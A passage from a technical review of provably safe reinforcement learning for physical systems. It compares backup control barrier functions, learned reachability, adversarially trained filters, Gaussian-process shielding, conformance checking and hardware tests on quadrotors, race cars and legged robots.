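| Invariant zonotopes converted to facets | State dimension | 6 states |
| Control barrier function | Proving that an allowed action exists in every safe state | 5 states (the race-track car) |
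| Predictive control | Solving a nonlinear problem online, with disturbances | 3D quadrotor, without a hard guarantee |
| Model checking | Number of discrete states | Cruise control and a grid world, in Krasowski and colleagues' survey |

These figures come from different tasks, so they are not a ranking of the techniques. The 20-state chain has an actuator for every mass, while a quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways.

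A disturbance can make a proof impossible at any dimension. If a gust can push harder than the motors, no safe set exists, and more computing power won't help. Finding a bound on the disturbance is a separate task from using it. In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff describe building scalable filters without knowing the disturbance set as an unresolved issue. They address it by fitting a linear model that accounts for a finite set of recorded data. A guarantee holds for the real system only if future disturbances also stay within what the model allows.

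A complicated specification can add dimensions to the state. If a car has to wait three seconds at a stop sign, the state must include a timer, and on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid with 100 points per dimension, the timer multiplies the number of points by 100. For zonotopes, the shape of the safe set matters more than the added dimension. A zonotope is convex, so it cannot wrap around an obstacle and may have to leave out all the safe states on the far side.

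A benchmark could separate these difficulties by changing one at a time. Schäfer and colleagues' chain of masses would suit this well because adding masses raises the dimension without changing the type of equation. Designers could also stiffen the springs to increase the nonlinearity, widen the disturbance bounds, or remove actuators. A method that fails at six masses with every actuator working is probably limited by dimension. Failure at two masses with a single actuator has a different cause, which a faster computer may not fix.

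## Whether a proof can be kept on larger systems

Most of the techniques in the last section require a lot of computation on larger systems because they describe the whole safe set before the system starts moving, as a grid, a list of facets or a polynomial. Researchers address this problem in two ways. One is to have the safety function simulate a recovery from the current state and check whether it succeeds, which keeps the hard guarantee without describing the whole safe set. The other is to learn the safe set or the dynamics from data, which works on larger systems but gives a weaker guarantee.

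### Testing a state by simulating a recovery

Yun and colleagues keep the hard guarantee. They build on backup control barrier functions, which need two ingredients: a small base set that someone has proved control-invariant, and a backup policy that tries to bring the system back to it. Let $\Phi(x,t)$ be the state that the system reaches from $x$ after following the backup policy for a time $t$. The safe set contains every state from which the recovery succeeds within a time limit $T$:

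$$\mathcal{C}_T=\{x:\ \Phi(x,t)\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{ for } 0\le t\le T,\ \text{ and }\ \Phi(x,T)\in\mathcal{B}\} ,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed states and $\mathcal{B}$ is the base set. This set is control-invariant, because from any state in it the system can follow the backup policy into the base set and stay there.

For the car in front of the wall, the base set could contain the states in which the car is stationary, and the backup policy could be full braking. With a recovery limit of 2 seconds, the car can recover from any speed up to 10 m/s if the wall is at least $v^2/10$ metres away. This is the same stopping-distance certificate, but the safety function computes it by simulation instead of from a formula. A backup policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² is also valid, but it recovers only from speeds up to 5 m/s and needs twice the distance, so it restricts the agent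 much more.

The backup policy can therefore be an unverified neural network, and only the base set needs a proof in advance. If the network has learned badly, its simulated recovery hits the wall or runs out of time, and the state does not count as safe. A bad network shrinks the safe set but can't add an unsafe state to it, as long as the simulation is exact.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. A recovery that reaches the base set after $N$ steps without breaking the rule earns a reward of $\beta^N$, and any other attempt earns nothing. For their quadrotor, $\beta$ is 0.99 and a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a recovery in one second earns 0.61 and one in two seconds earns 0.37. Faster recoveries earn more, and they let the policy reach the base set from more states within the time limit.

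Model predictive shielding also simulates a recovery, but it only accepts or rejects the proposed action. A backup control barrier function gives explicit limits on the action, which projection needs. It does this by calculating how a small departure from the backup action $a_b$ would change each later moment of the recovery. For every such moment $t$, the condition simplifies to

$$\nabla h(x_t)^\top\,\Psi_t\,g(x)\,(a-a_b)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x_t)\big) ,$$

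where $x_t=\Phi(x,t)$, $h$ is the safety margin, $g(x)$ describes how the action affects the current rate of change of the state, and $\Psi_t$ describes how a change in the current state carries through to time $t$. A similar condition keeps the end of the recovery inside the base set. The backup action itself always satisfies these conditions, so the projection always has a solution.

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. Full braking, at −5 m/s², would stop it after 2 seconds with 2 m to spare. For each m/s² that the action $a$ is above −5, that final distance shrinks by 2 m per second, so with $\alpha(h)=h$ the condition is $2(a+5)\le 2$, or $a\le-4$. The barrier condition built from the stopping-distance formula gave the same limit. The plain distance to the wall failed as a barrier function because its rate of change doesn't depend on the current action. It works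 here because the current action affects the distances later in the recovery.

All the conditions are linear in the action, so the projection is a small convex problem, with four unknowns and 110 inequalities for the quadrotor. The state dimension affects only the simulation and the calculation of $\Psi_t$, whose running time grows at most with the cube of the dimension. Going from 10 to 20 state variables would multiply that time by at most eight, whereas the number of points in a grid with 100 points per dimension would grow by a factor of $10^{20}$.

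### The quadrotor loop under a ceiling

The quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m while doing a full somersault. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, but the safety specification sets a ceiling of 3 m, so a safe agent cannot follow the top of the loop. The state consists of three positions, three velocities and four numbers describing the orientation. The agent commands the thrust and three rotation rates.

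Yun and colleagues used the same number of seeds and test episodes as in the lane-keeping comparison and averaged the errors the same way.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m | 0.78 m/s |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m | 1.69 m/s |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m | 4.07 m/s |
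| Barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m | 5.27 m/s |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 2.24 m/s |

Even ignoring the quadrotor's dynamics, the ceiling forces a position error of at least 0.19 m. Hovering at the centre of the loop would give an error of 1.5 m. Model predictive shielding and the barrier filter had even larger errors, so they kept the quadrotor safe but hardly flew the loop.

The barrier filter's condition restricts only the thrust, because the rotation rates affect the height less directly, so the filter can't turn the quadrotor away from the ceiling. Yun and colleagues chose this version because the techniques for constructing a better certificate were impractical for this system. The result reflects how hard it is to find a good barrier function in ten dimensions, and is weak evidence of how well a good one would perform.

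The comparison between the two backup policies is the most informative because nothing else changed. The learned policy recovered from 84% of the sampled states, and the hand-designed one from 60%. Just below the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The loop's best path runs through that region, which explains why the learned backup reduced the position error by more than half.

Training the backup policy took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours. A decision took 0.62 milliseconds on average, while the quadrotor needs a command every 20 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues then added a wall on either side, which raised the number of inequalities to 312 and the decision time to 0.82 milliseconds. All 10,000 test episodes remained safe.

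The task policy trains with the projection as its last layer, the placement that slowed down TD3 in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments. Yun and colleagues did not test placing the projection in the environment instead, so their results don't show whether this placement hurt their agents. They compared the best of their ten agents with one that had trained without projection and was given it only for the test. Both were always safe, but training with the projection cut the tracking errors by 41 to 45%. When the team removed the projection from the agent trained with it, the agent went through the ceiling in every episode, by about half a metre on average. The network had learned to rely on the projection, so the safety guarantee holds only when the two are used together.

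### How much the proof assumes

The theorem requires a known, deterministic model in which the action enters linearly. An exact model is important because the safe set is computed by simulation. If the car's real brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² and the simulation uses 5, a car at 10 m/s needs 11.1 m to stop, but the safety function treats 10 m as enough. The learned backup policy does not protect against this error because it was trained in the same simulation.

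Wind or sensor noise causes a similar problem, because one simulated recovery proves safety only if the system has a single possible future. With disturbances, the safety function would have to follow a reachable set through the whole recovery, which takes 100 steps for the quadrotor, and the difficulties with nonlinearity described in the last section would return as the set widened. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and physical tests for future work.

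The conditions are also enforced only when the agent issues a command. Yun and colleagues use $\alpha(h)=4h$ in both tasks, so at 12 m the distance condition requires the car to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. If the car braked at exactly 1 m/s² for half a second, it would be 7.1 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s and would need 9 m to stop. With 20 commands a second, as in the team's lane-keeping task, the margin falls only from 2 m to 1.6 m before the next check. The guarantee therefore needs "a sufficiently fast control rate", and a benchmark should require papers to report that rate.

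A smaller concern is that the code checks the quadrotor's height during the recovery only every 0.02 seconds. Thrust and gravity together can accelerate the quadrotor downwards at no more than five times $g$, so if it is below the ceiling at two consecutive checks, it can rise at most 2.5 mm above the ceiling between them. Lowering the ceiling used in the check by that amount would rule out violations between checks.

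The base set deserves more scrutiny because the rest of the proof depends on it. Yun and colleagues prove that a linear controller keeps the system inside a small enough ellipsoid around hover. The ellipsoid is small enough if it does not cross the ceiling, the controller stays within the actuator limits, and the nonlinear terms are too weak to push the system out. The implementation details for the quadrotor include figures for the ceiling and the actuators but none for the nonlinear terms. The condition on the nonlinear terms therefore still needs checking, which a verification tool could probably do for a set this small.

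The system is also somewhat simpler than "ten dimensions" implies. The four numbers describing orientation form a vector of length one, so only nine variables are independent, and the quadrotor is assumed to follow commanded rotation rates instantly. The specification also sets no minimum height, so a recovery may pass below ground level. Still, this is a hard guarantee for an aggressive, strongly nonlinear manoeuvre in a system too large for a grid. For such a system, the other general methods discussed so far either need a simplified model or give a weaker guarantee.

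### Learned reachability functions with a statistical check

The alternative is to let a neural network represent the safe set directly. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the Hamilton-Jacobi grid with a network that takes a state and a time and returns the value function. Training needs no solved examples, because the loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The computation required depends on the complexity of the safe set's shape, not directly on the number of state variables. The method was demonstrated on a nine-dimensional collision problem and a ten-dimensional narrow passage, and *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) develops it further.

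The network can be wrong, and a positive value for a state from which a crash is unavoidable would break the induction argument. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, therefore correct the learned value $\tilde V$ by

$$\delta=\max\{\tilde V(x):\ \text{the learned controller fails from } x\} .$$

Every state with a value above $\delta$ is safe under the learned controller. This would be a hard guarantee if $\delta$ were exact, but finding the exact $\delta$ requires checking every state, so in practice it is estimated from random samples. The correction is also sensitive to outliers, because one badly misjudged state can force the method to discard a large part of the safe set.

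Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, tolerate some failures instead. They draw $N$ random states from the claimed safe set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the $k$ failures. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta ,$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound again, with random states in place of test episodes. Nothing in the formula depends on the state dimension, which is the main attraction. With $\beta=10^{-16}$, the confidence level in their example, about 3.7 million simulations without a failure establish that at least 99.999% of the set is safe.

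The example has three cars that drive at constant speed and must not collide, with nine state variables in total. When Lin and Bansal relaxed the safety requirement from 99.999% to 99.974%, the volume of the verified set rose from 0.56 to 0.81, but the weaker requirement allows about one state in 3,800 in the larger set to be unsafe. A system that passed through 50 randomly chosen states a second could reach an unsafe one about every 77 seconds.

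The reward influences which states a reinforcement learning agent visits. If the reward is highest near the edge of the safe set, the agent will learn to go there, and a network that is slightly wrong about where the edge lies makes its mistakes in the same place. The bound holds for the sampling distribution and for a fixed time horizon. It doesn't limit how often a trained agent ends up in one of the bad states, so it can't replace the induction argument.

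### Filters trained against an adversary

The largest systems in this group are legged robots. *MAGICS* (2024) treats safety as a game in which a fallback policy tries to keep the robot from falling and an adversary tries to make it fall. Both are neural networks trained against each other, alongside a critic that estimates the game's outcome. After training, a filter can switch to the fallback when the critic's estimate drops too low. A rollout filter instead simulates the agent's proposed action followed by the fallback, both against the adversary, and rejects the action if the simulated robot fails.

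A rollout filter resembles Yun and colleagues' recovery test. A successful recovery proves that the state is safe when there are no disturbances, but when there is an adversary, it proves only that the robot survives that adversary. *MAGICS* converges to a local solution of the game, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy slightly. If the adversary has learned to push the robot forwards, the filter may accept a state from which a sideways push would topple it. A hard guarantee would require a proof that no permitted push is worse than the learned one.

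*Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a learned filter to a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables. The robot has to jump across a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe. In simulation, a trained adversary pushes its body with up to 30 newtons, in any direction and at any point. The filter had a significantly higher success rate than both methods it was compared with. One of those methods required only that the robot reach the far side without a failure. The robot often got there but could still fall on landing, because the method did not require it to be in a safe state after arrival. Yun and colleagues' base set has to be control-invariant for the same reason.

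*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the *MAGICS* algorithm in a contest between robots, where each robot's filter simulates the opponent's worst expected action. The policy receives 62 observations and controls 12 actions. The paper describes the trained filter as a scalable approximation to the exact reachability analysis that would give a perfect filter. Because these filters are approximations, they have no proven bound, although the *MAGICS* filter kept a physical Unitree Go2 upright while a person tugged at it.

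### Shielding with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli study the case where the dynamics are unknown. Their agent collects data while it acts, and a Gaussian process fitted to the data predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. They assume the designer already has a linear backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. They compute this set with Schäfer and colleagues' zonotope algorithm.

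Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then ran for $N$ steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid of likely states, which is larger where the model has little data. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set; otherwise, the backup controller acts.

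If each check fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, the probability of a violation during an episode is at most the sum of these risks. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, $\varepsilon_t$ is $10^{-4}$ and an episode has 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe episode is 90%. On the other tasks it is between 90% and 99%. (The results table gives $\varepsilon_t$ as $10^{-5}$, but the printed bound of 98% for the 200-step cart-pole matches $10^{-4}$.) The bound covers only one episode, so a 2% risk in each of 50 independent cart-pole episodes would allow a 64% chance of at least one violation.

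This bound also requires the Gaussian process to be well calibrated, which the theorem assumes with probability $1-\delta$, and the predicted states to be close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli found support for the second condition in most of their environments. The first failed early in training, when the shielded agents broke the rules, so the method doesn't protect the stage of training when the agent has learned least.

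Goodall and Belardinelli set the size of the ellipsoids using a cutoff from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives the intended risk for a single linear limit at a single step. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.2% of the distribution rather than 99.99%. When several limits apply over many steps, the risks add up, so the true bound is weaker than the stated one.

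By the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety of 100% on all ten tasks, which is better than the bound. On the Hopper, which has 11 observation dimensions and is the largest task, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup controller kept the robot upright and collected the full survival reward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small invariant set around one balanced position. They also expect the Gaussian process to require a lot of computation above about 20 dimensions.

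### Putting both groups in one table

Goodall and Belardinelli put methods with different guarantees in one table, and they call the comparison unfair in both directions. Model predictive shielding needs exact, deterministic dynamics, so they made its tasks easier by removing the noise and disturbances. The cost-limited learners had harder tasks because they had no backup controller or invariant set.

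All the shielding methods score 100% on safety, and their returns don't distinguish them well either. The new method had the highest return among the fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, but it tied on two of these, and on four others its lead was smaller than the runner-up's standard error. The scores also depend on the set-up. Model predictive shielding was always safe here but failed in about 2% of Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping episodes.

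A shared table would at least have to state what each guarantee covers:

| Approach | What is guaranteed | For which states | Largest example discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup with projection | No violation, ever, if the model is exact | Every state from which the simulated recovery succeeds | Quadrotor, 10 states |
| Learned reachability with sampling | At most a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$ | Random states from the claimed safe set, over a fixed time | Three cars, 9 states (10 without the statistical check) |
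| Filter trained against an adversary | Nothing formal | Only the tested situations | Four-legged robot, 36 states |
| Gaussian process shielding | 90 to 99% per episode, if the model is calibrated | Starting states inside the invariant set | Hopper, 11 observations |

The percentages in the second column aren't comparable. The 99.974% for the three cars is a share of states, while the 98% for the cart-pole is a probability for a whole episode. Converting one into the other requires knowing which states the agent will visit.

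Oh and colleagues argue that the probability of catastrophic failure must be exactly zero, and they criticise Gaussian process methods for offering only high-probability guarantees and scaling poorly. Goodall and Belardinelli reply in effect that hard guarantees require knowledge that designers often lack, such as the exact dynamics. Yun and colleagues accept this but draw the opposite conclusion, that formal guarantees are generally impossible without such knowledge.

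Both objections are sound, but they concern different risks. A probabilistic bound leaves a known risk even if the model is correct, and 2% per episode is far too high for a machine that works near people. A hard guarantee removes this risk but leaves the unknown risk that the model is wrong. A conformant model with bounded disturbances would reduce the second risk without bringing back the first. None of the four approaches combines such a model with a hard guarantee on a strongly nonlinear system of ten or more state variables.

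The two groups can still share a task. A benchmark open to every team could use the same quadrotor, the same ceiling and published bounds on the wind. Tracking errors would be comparable across entries. Teams would need to describe their guarantees in words in a separate column, and those whose proofs ignore the wind would have to state this there, even if their quadrotor never touched the ceiling.

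## Whether small models are enough for physical systems

Yun and colleagues flew their ten-state quadrotor only in simulation. Krasowski and colleagues also used simulated systems, with at most six state variables, but they argue that their results are likely to transfer to real machines. Engineers often simplify a complex machine to a model with few state variables and add a disturbance to cover whatever the model leaves out. If a real robot's safety function uses a four-state model, a four-state benchmark is a realistic test.

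### Conformance checking

The added disturbance has to be large enough to make the model conformant. To find out how large, engineers run the real machine, record its states and actions, and compare each step with the model's prediction:

$$w_k = x_{k+1}-f(x_k,a_k) ,$$

where $f$ is the model and $w_k$ the disturbance that would explain the difference. The disturbance set must contain every $w_k$, or the engineers have to enlarge it. Sensor errors need a set of their own, because the recorded states are not exact either.

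Suppose the car in front of the wall brakes fully in four tests. The model predicts 5 m/s² each time, but the tests give 5.1, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.6. The largest deviation is 0.4, so the engineers let the real acceleration differ from the commanded one by up to $W=0.4$ m/s². The safety function can now count on braking of only $5-W$, and the condition for a safe state becomes

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2(5-W)} .$$

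The next table shows how the safe set shrinks as $W$ grows. The third column is for a car 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, whose controller chooses an action every half second. The last column compares the safe set's area within any fixed distance of the wall with its area at $W=0$.

| Bound $W$ (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Accepted accelerations (m/s²) | Area of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
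| 0 | 10.0 m | −5 to −2.85 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 10.9 m | −5 to −3.86 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 11.9 m | −5 to −4.91 | 92% |
| 1 | 12.5 m | None | 89% |
| 4.5 | 100 m | None | 32% |

A bound of 0.4 removes only 4% of the safe states but almost half of the safe accelerations at 12 m. With a bound of 0.8, the car has to brake almost fully, so replacement, projection and masking all lead to nearly the same action. If the bound reaches 5, the brakes might have no effect, so no moving car is safe.

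The hard guarantee then depends on how well the tests represent later use. Krasowski and colleagues claim only that conformance checking can make the model cover *recorded* behaviour. If all four tests took place on a dry road, the model may be wrong on a wet one. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* likewise notes that unexpected changes in a system or its surroundings can invalidate a guarantee.

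Even on the same road, the largest recorded deviation may be too small to use as a bound. If all deviations are independent draws from one distribution, the next one exceeds the previous $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is one in five after four tests. Even after 1,000 recorded steps, a car that decides twice a second would have a deviation above the bound about once every eight minutes. Most of these steps would do no harm, because the car is rarely at the edge of the safe set, but the proof no longer covers them. Engineers can add a margin, but they can't determine from the data alone how large it should be.

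A monitor can check the model while the machine is running. Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control method compares recent transitions with the model. Their 2019 version keeps several candidate models and stays safe if at least one is correct at all times. In the car, a monitor could detect the wet road only after the brakes had performed worse than predicted.

Conformance extends the safety guarantee to the real machine, but it doesn't determine which correction helps the agent learn best there. In the survey's experiments, the disturbance was random. On a real car, much of it would come from variables the model omits, such as tyre temperature, and the agent might learn to predict their effects. A little evidence suggests that the ranking of corrections still holds on real machines. According to the survey, Fisac and colleagues (2019) argue that in uncertain real environments, replacing an unsafe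 action with the one that leads furthest from danger performs better than projection. Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor flights also support using a penalty.

### Machines that need a large disturbance bound

For some machines, any small model may be so inaccurate that a bound covering its errors leaves no useful states in the safe set. Legged robots are the obvious candidates, because their feet slip and hit things.

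Suppose a small model treats a legged robot as a point that moves at the commanded velocity, up to 0.5 m/s. If the legs follow the command to within 0.1 m/s, the robot can always retreat from an obstacle at 0.4 m/s or more. But if a slipping foot can make the body lurch forwards at 0.6 m/s, and the model allows this disturbance at any time and for any duration, the robot may be unable to retreat, so no starting distance guarantees that it will never hit the obstacle.

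The engineers could add the feet and their contact with the ground to the model, which would reduce the unexplained motion but raise the state dimension. They could also describe the disturbance more precisely. If a slip lasts at most 0.2 seconds, a robot standing still lurches at most 12 cm. A 12 cm margin is then enough if the robot always recovers before the next slip. The engineers would have to justify the limits on how long slips last and how often they occur.

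A crude model can also work for something very complex. A person's body has many degrees of freedom, but a robot arm may need only an upper limit on hand speed, say 2 m/s. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, it has to start braking while the hand is still 0.4 m from its path. This reduces performance somewhat, because the arm also stops for people who were not going to reach towards it.

Several researchers doubt that models are good enough for complex machines. Rao and colleagues write that strictly safe model-based methods suffer from accumulating model errors and heavy computation, particularly where the dynamics are complex or unmodelled. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, call methods that need accurate models less practical for humanoid robots. Neither group gives the disturbance bound that such a robot would need, so their objection is plausible but unquantified. The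 best way to assess it is to look at the machines on which researchers have tried these methods.

### Physical experiments in the survey

In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues appear to mark six of the 47 papers (13%) as including physical experiments. About half of the papers used a high-fidelity simulator instead. In the text, they describe only Kochdumper and colleagues' test as physical, so the marks are the only evidence for the other five in this table.

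| Paper | Machine or application | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Akametalu and colleagues (2014) | Quadrotor | Replacement |
| Fisac and colleagues (2019) | Quadrotor | Replacement |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | Driving | Replacement |
| Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) | Small race car | Projection |
| Pham and colleagues (2018) | Robot arm | Projection |
| Li and colleagues (2019) | Robot arms | Projection |

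None of the six uses masking, so the survey offers no hardware evidence about it.

The two quadrotor papers illustrate the transfer argument. The usual quadrotor model has 12 state variables, but both papers verify only vertical motion, which needs just two and so fits on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. The small model works partly because it restricts the task. The agent learns only to climb and descend, and something else has to keep the quadrotor level and in place.

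*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses action replacement for robots that work near people. The survey lists it as tested in a high-fidelity simulator, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the approach works on a physical arm.

We would need a comparable figure for reinforcement learning in general to tell whether the 13% share means that provably safe methods are tested on hardware unusually rarely. Many of the papers introduce a new method, and new methods are normally tested in simulation first.

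### A race car, a wheeled robot and a humanoid

Three hardware tests show how much the verified model can differ from the machine. In the table, the full state includes only positions and velocities, so a free body without wheels or joints has 12 state variables.

| Machine | Full state | Safety model | Learning on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH race car | At least 12 | 5 state variables | No |
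| Turtlebot 2 | At least 12 | Approximate model (3 state variables in the usual one) | Yes |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 12, plus 2 per joint | Reduced model of the robot's motion | No |

The race car has the most complete safety argument. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) models a car about half a metre long. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, speed, heading and the accumulated error of a built-in speed controller. The agent chooses a desired speed of up to 0.5 m/s and a steering command.

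The team used conformance checking on recorded drives to determine the disturbance, which was at most 0.007 m/s² in acceleration and 0.013 radians per second in turning rate. A constant turning error of that size moves the car about 1.3 cm sideways over the 2-second planning horizon. The bound on position measurement error, up to about 6 cm, matters more. These results clearly support the transfer argument, but the car drove at only about a third of walking pace. The model ignores tyre slip, which is reasonable at this speed but would not be at racing speed.

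The safety function encloses every state the car could reach over the next 2 seconds, adds the car's length and width, and checks whether the result overlaps with obstacles detected by a laser scanner. If it does, the function projects the action. Each projection took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's onboard processor, during which a car at full speed travels 7 cm. In the published test, the agent reached its goal with the projection but crashed into an obstacle without it.

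Kochdumper and colleagues trained the agent in simulation without the safety function, so the test covers only the trained agent in use. The guarantee extends only 2 seconds ahead, or about one metre at full speed, so the car could still enter a dead end with no safe way out. The team suggests either adding a failsafe planner that takes over or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop. Either remedy could supply the induction step that a lasting guarantee needs.

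In simulation, the same team did train an agent with the safety function active, on the planar quadrotor from safe-control-gym. The agent never broke the rule during training and converged after 400,000 steps, compared with 2 million for an agent trained with a penalty for violations. They conclude that this agent could have trained directly on the physical system, but their only hardware test is the car.

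Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trained on the hardware itself, a small wheeled robot called Turtlebot 2. They started from an approximate model and made the safety filter more conservative where the model did not match the robot. This could avoid the need for a single large bound that covers every situation, but safety then depends on how well the filter estimates the mismatch in places the robot has not yet visited. They report safe learning with "minimal human intervention". This is encouraging evidence for training on a real robot, though a successful run does not prove that the estimate always covers the mismatch.

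The humanoid is the hardest of the three machines and has the weakest guarantee. Yang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, passing its actions through a filter that uses a control barrier function, and added a reward for actions that satisfy the barrier condition. The filter uses a reduced model, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass, that leaves out most of the joints.

Their theorem concerns a point that moves exactly at the commanded velocity and stays within a bounded region. After $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$, its safety margin $h$ satisfies

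$$h(q_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t} ,$$

where $q$ is the point's position and $\mu$ bounds the error from treating $h$ as linear during each step. If $h$ is the distance to a flat wall, $\mu$ is zero. With $\alpha=1$ per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, a point that starts 1 m from the wall is still at least 0.37 m away after one second. For curved boundaries, the last term allows a small violation, which disappears as the steps get shorter.

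A walking robot follows the commanded velocity only approximately, and the theorem does not account for the error. Conformance checking would have to bound this error. Yang and colleagues also removed the filter before putting the policy on the robot, because humanoids have little time and computing power for each decision and noisy sensors make it hard to estimate their state. As a result, nothing checks the policy's actions while the robot is in use.

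Even so, the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail, but Yun and colleagues' quadrotor rose above the ceiling in every episode once they removed its projection. The added reward may explain part of the difference, since it teaches the network to propose safe actions. But the tasks also differ, and neither result proves that an unfiltered network is safe in every state.

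*Rethinking Robot Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, also reports that a safety mechanism reliably avoided collisions on a real humanoid in cluttered surroundings. The learned safety function is imperfect, so its limits on an action can conflict, and the method has to handle cases where no action satisfies them all. A hard guarantee would rule out such cases in advance. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applies predictive safety filtering to locomotion policies for legged robots.

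The hardware evidence supports small models for slow wheeled machines and for vertical flight. For legged robots, researchers have shown that a small model can help in training or use, but these humanoid results do not include a disturbance bound that would turn them into a proof of safety.

### Other explanations for the lack of deployments

Krasowski and colleagues attribute the shortage of real applications to missing benchmarks, computing time, narrow safety specifications, the expertise that verification requires, and a lack of theory about how the corrections affect learning. They discuss unverified perception as a separate limitation. Which of these explanations applies depends on the machine.

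Computing time matters most for fast robots and changing surroundings. A car moving at 10 m/s would travel 1.4 m in the 0.14 seconds the F1TENTH car needed for a projection. Kochdumper and colleagues describe a way to keep this delay from invalidating the proof. The safety function reserves a fixed time for its calculation, predicts every state the car could reach by then, and starts from that set. If the calculation does not finish in time, the car follows its previous safe plan. The delay then reduces performance rather than safety, because the larger starting set rules out more actions.

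Much of the computation can also happen before the machine starts. For the F1TENTH car, five precomputed reachable sets were enough, because its motion does not depend on where it is or which way it faces. The planar quadrotor needed 256. The number of sets generally grows exponentially with the state dimension, so precomputation works best for small models.

Precomputing a Hamilton-Jacobi safe set is less useful if the obstacles move. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that the solver has to start again whenever the obstacles change, which is too slow for a deployed robot. A neural network trained on many arrangements of obstacles avoids this, but it may classify unsafe states as safe in rare arrangements. Jang and Xiao limit the problem to nearby obstacles, so that preparing for a new scene takes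 milliseconds, and design the network so that its remaining errors tend to be conservative.

Narrow specifications are a bigger obstacle on public roads than in a warehouse. A warehouse robot that never hits anything may already be safe enough to use, but a car also has to obey traffic rules. In a simulated test on 2,000 traffic scenarios, Kochdumper and colleagues' safety function prevented all ten collisions that the unprotected agent caused, and the agent reached its goal in 96.3% of scenarios instead of 95.4%. The safety proof assumed that the other drivers obeyed the traffic rules. When such rules are written as formulas, the work of checking a formula can grow exponentially with its length.

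Expertise is required, but better software could reduce how much. Kochdumper and colleagues write that programs can tune the settings for reachability analysis automatically. Designers still have to choose the form of the control commands, the planning horizon and how often to replan. They also need a model of the machine and enough recordings to check it, and they have to repeat this work if the tyres or payload change.

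Perception is the hardest of these problems to solve with more computing power. Conformance checking bounded the F1TENTH car's position error, but the car relied on a laser scanner to detect obstacles. If the scanner misses a glass door, the calculation leaves the door out, and the car drives into it even though the proof remains valid for the obstacles that were detected. Verifying the perception system may be manageable for a machine on a fixed track with reliable position sensors. For a robot that recognises people with a camera, designers would need a bound on what the recognition software can miss, and none of the hardware tests above supplies one.

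Many teams may also have little need for provable safety during training, because they can train in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The race car and the humanoid were both trained this way. These teams need a guarantee only once the finished policy runs on the machine, so methods that verify or filter a trained policy may be enough. This works only if the simulator is good enough, and *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) still calls the transfer to the real world an open challenge. Provably safe training is most valuable where a robot has to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, and of the three machines above, only the Turtlebot did that.
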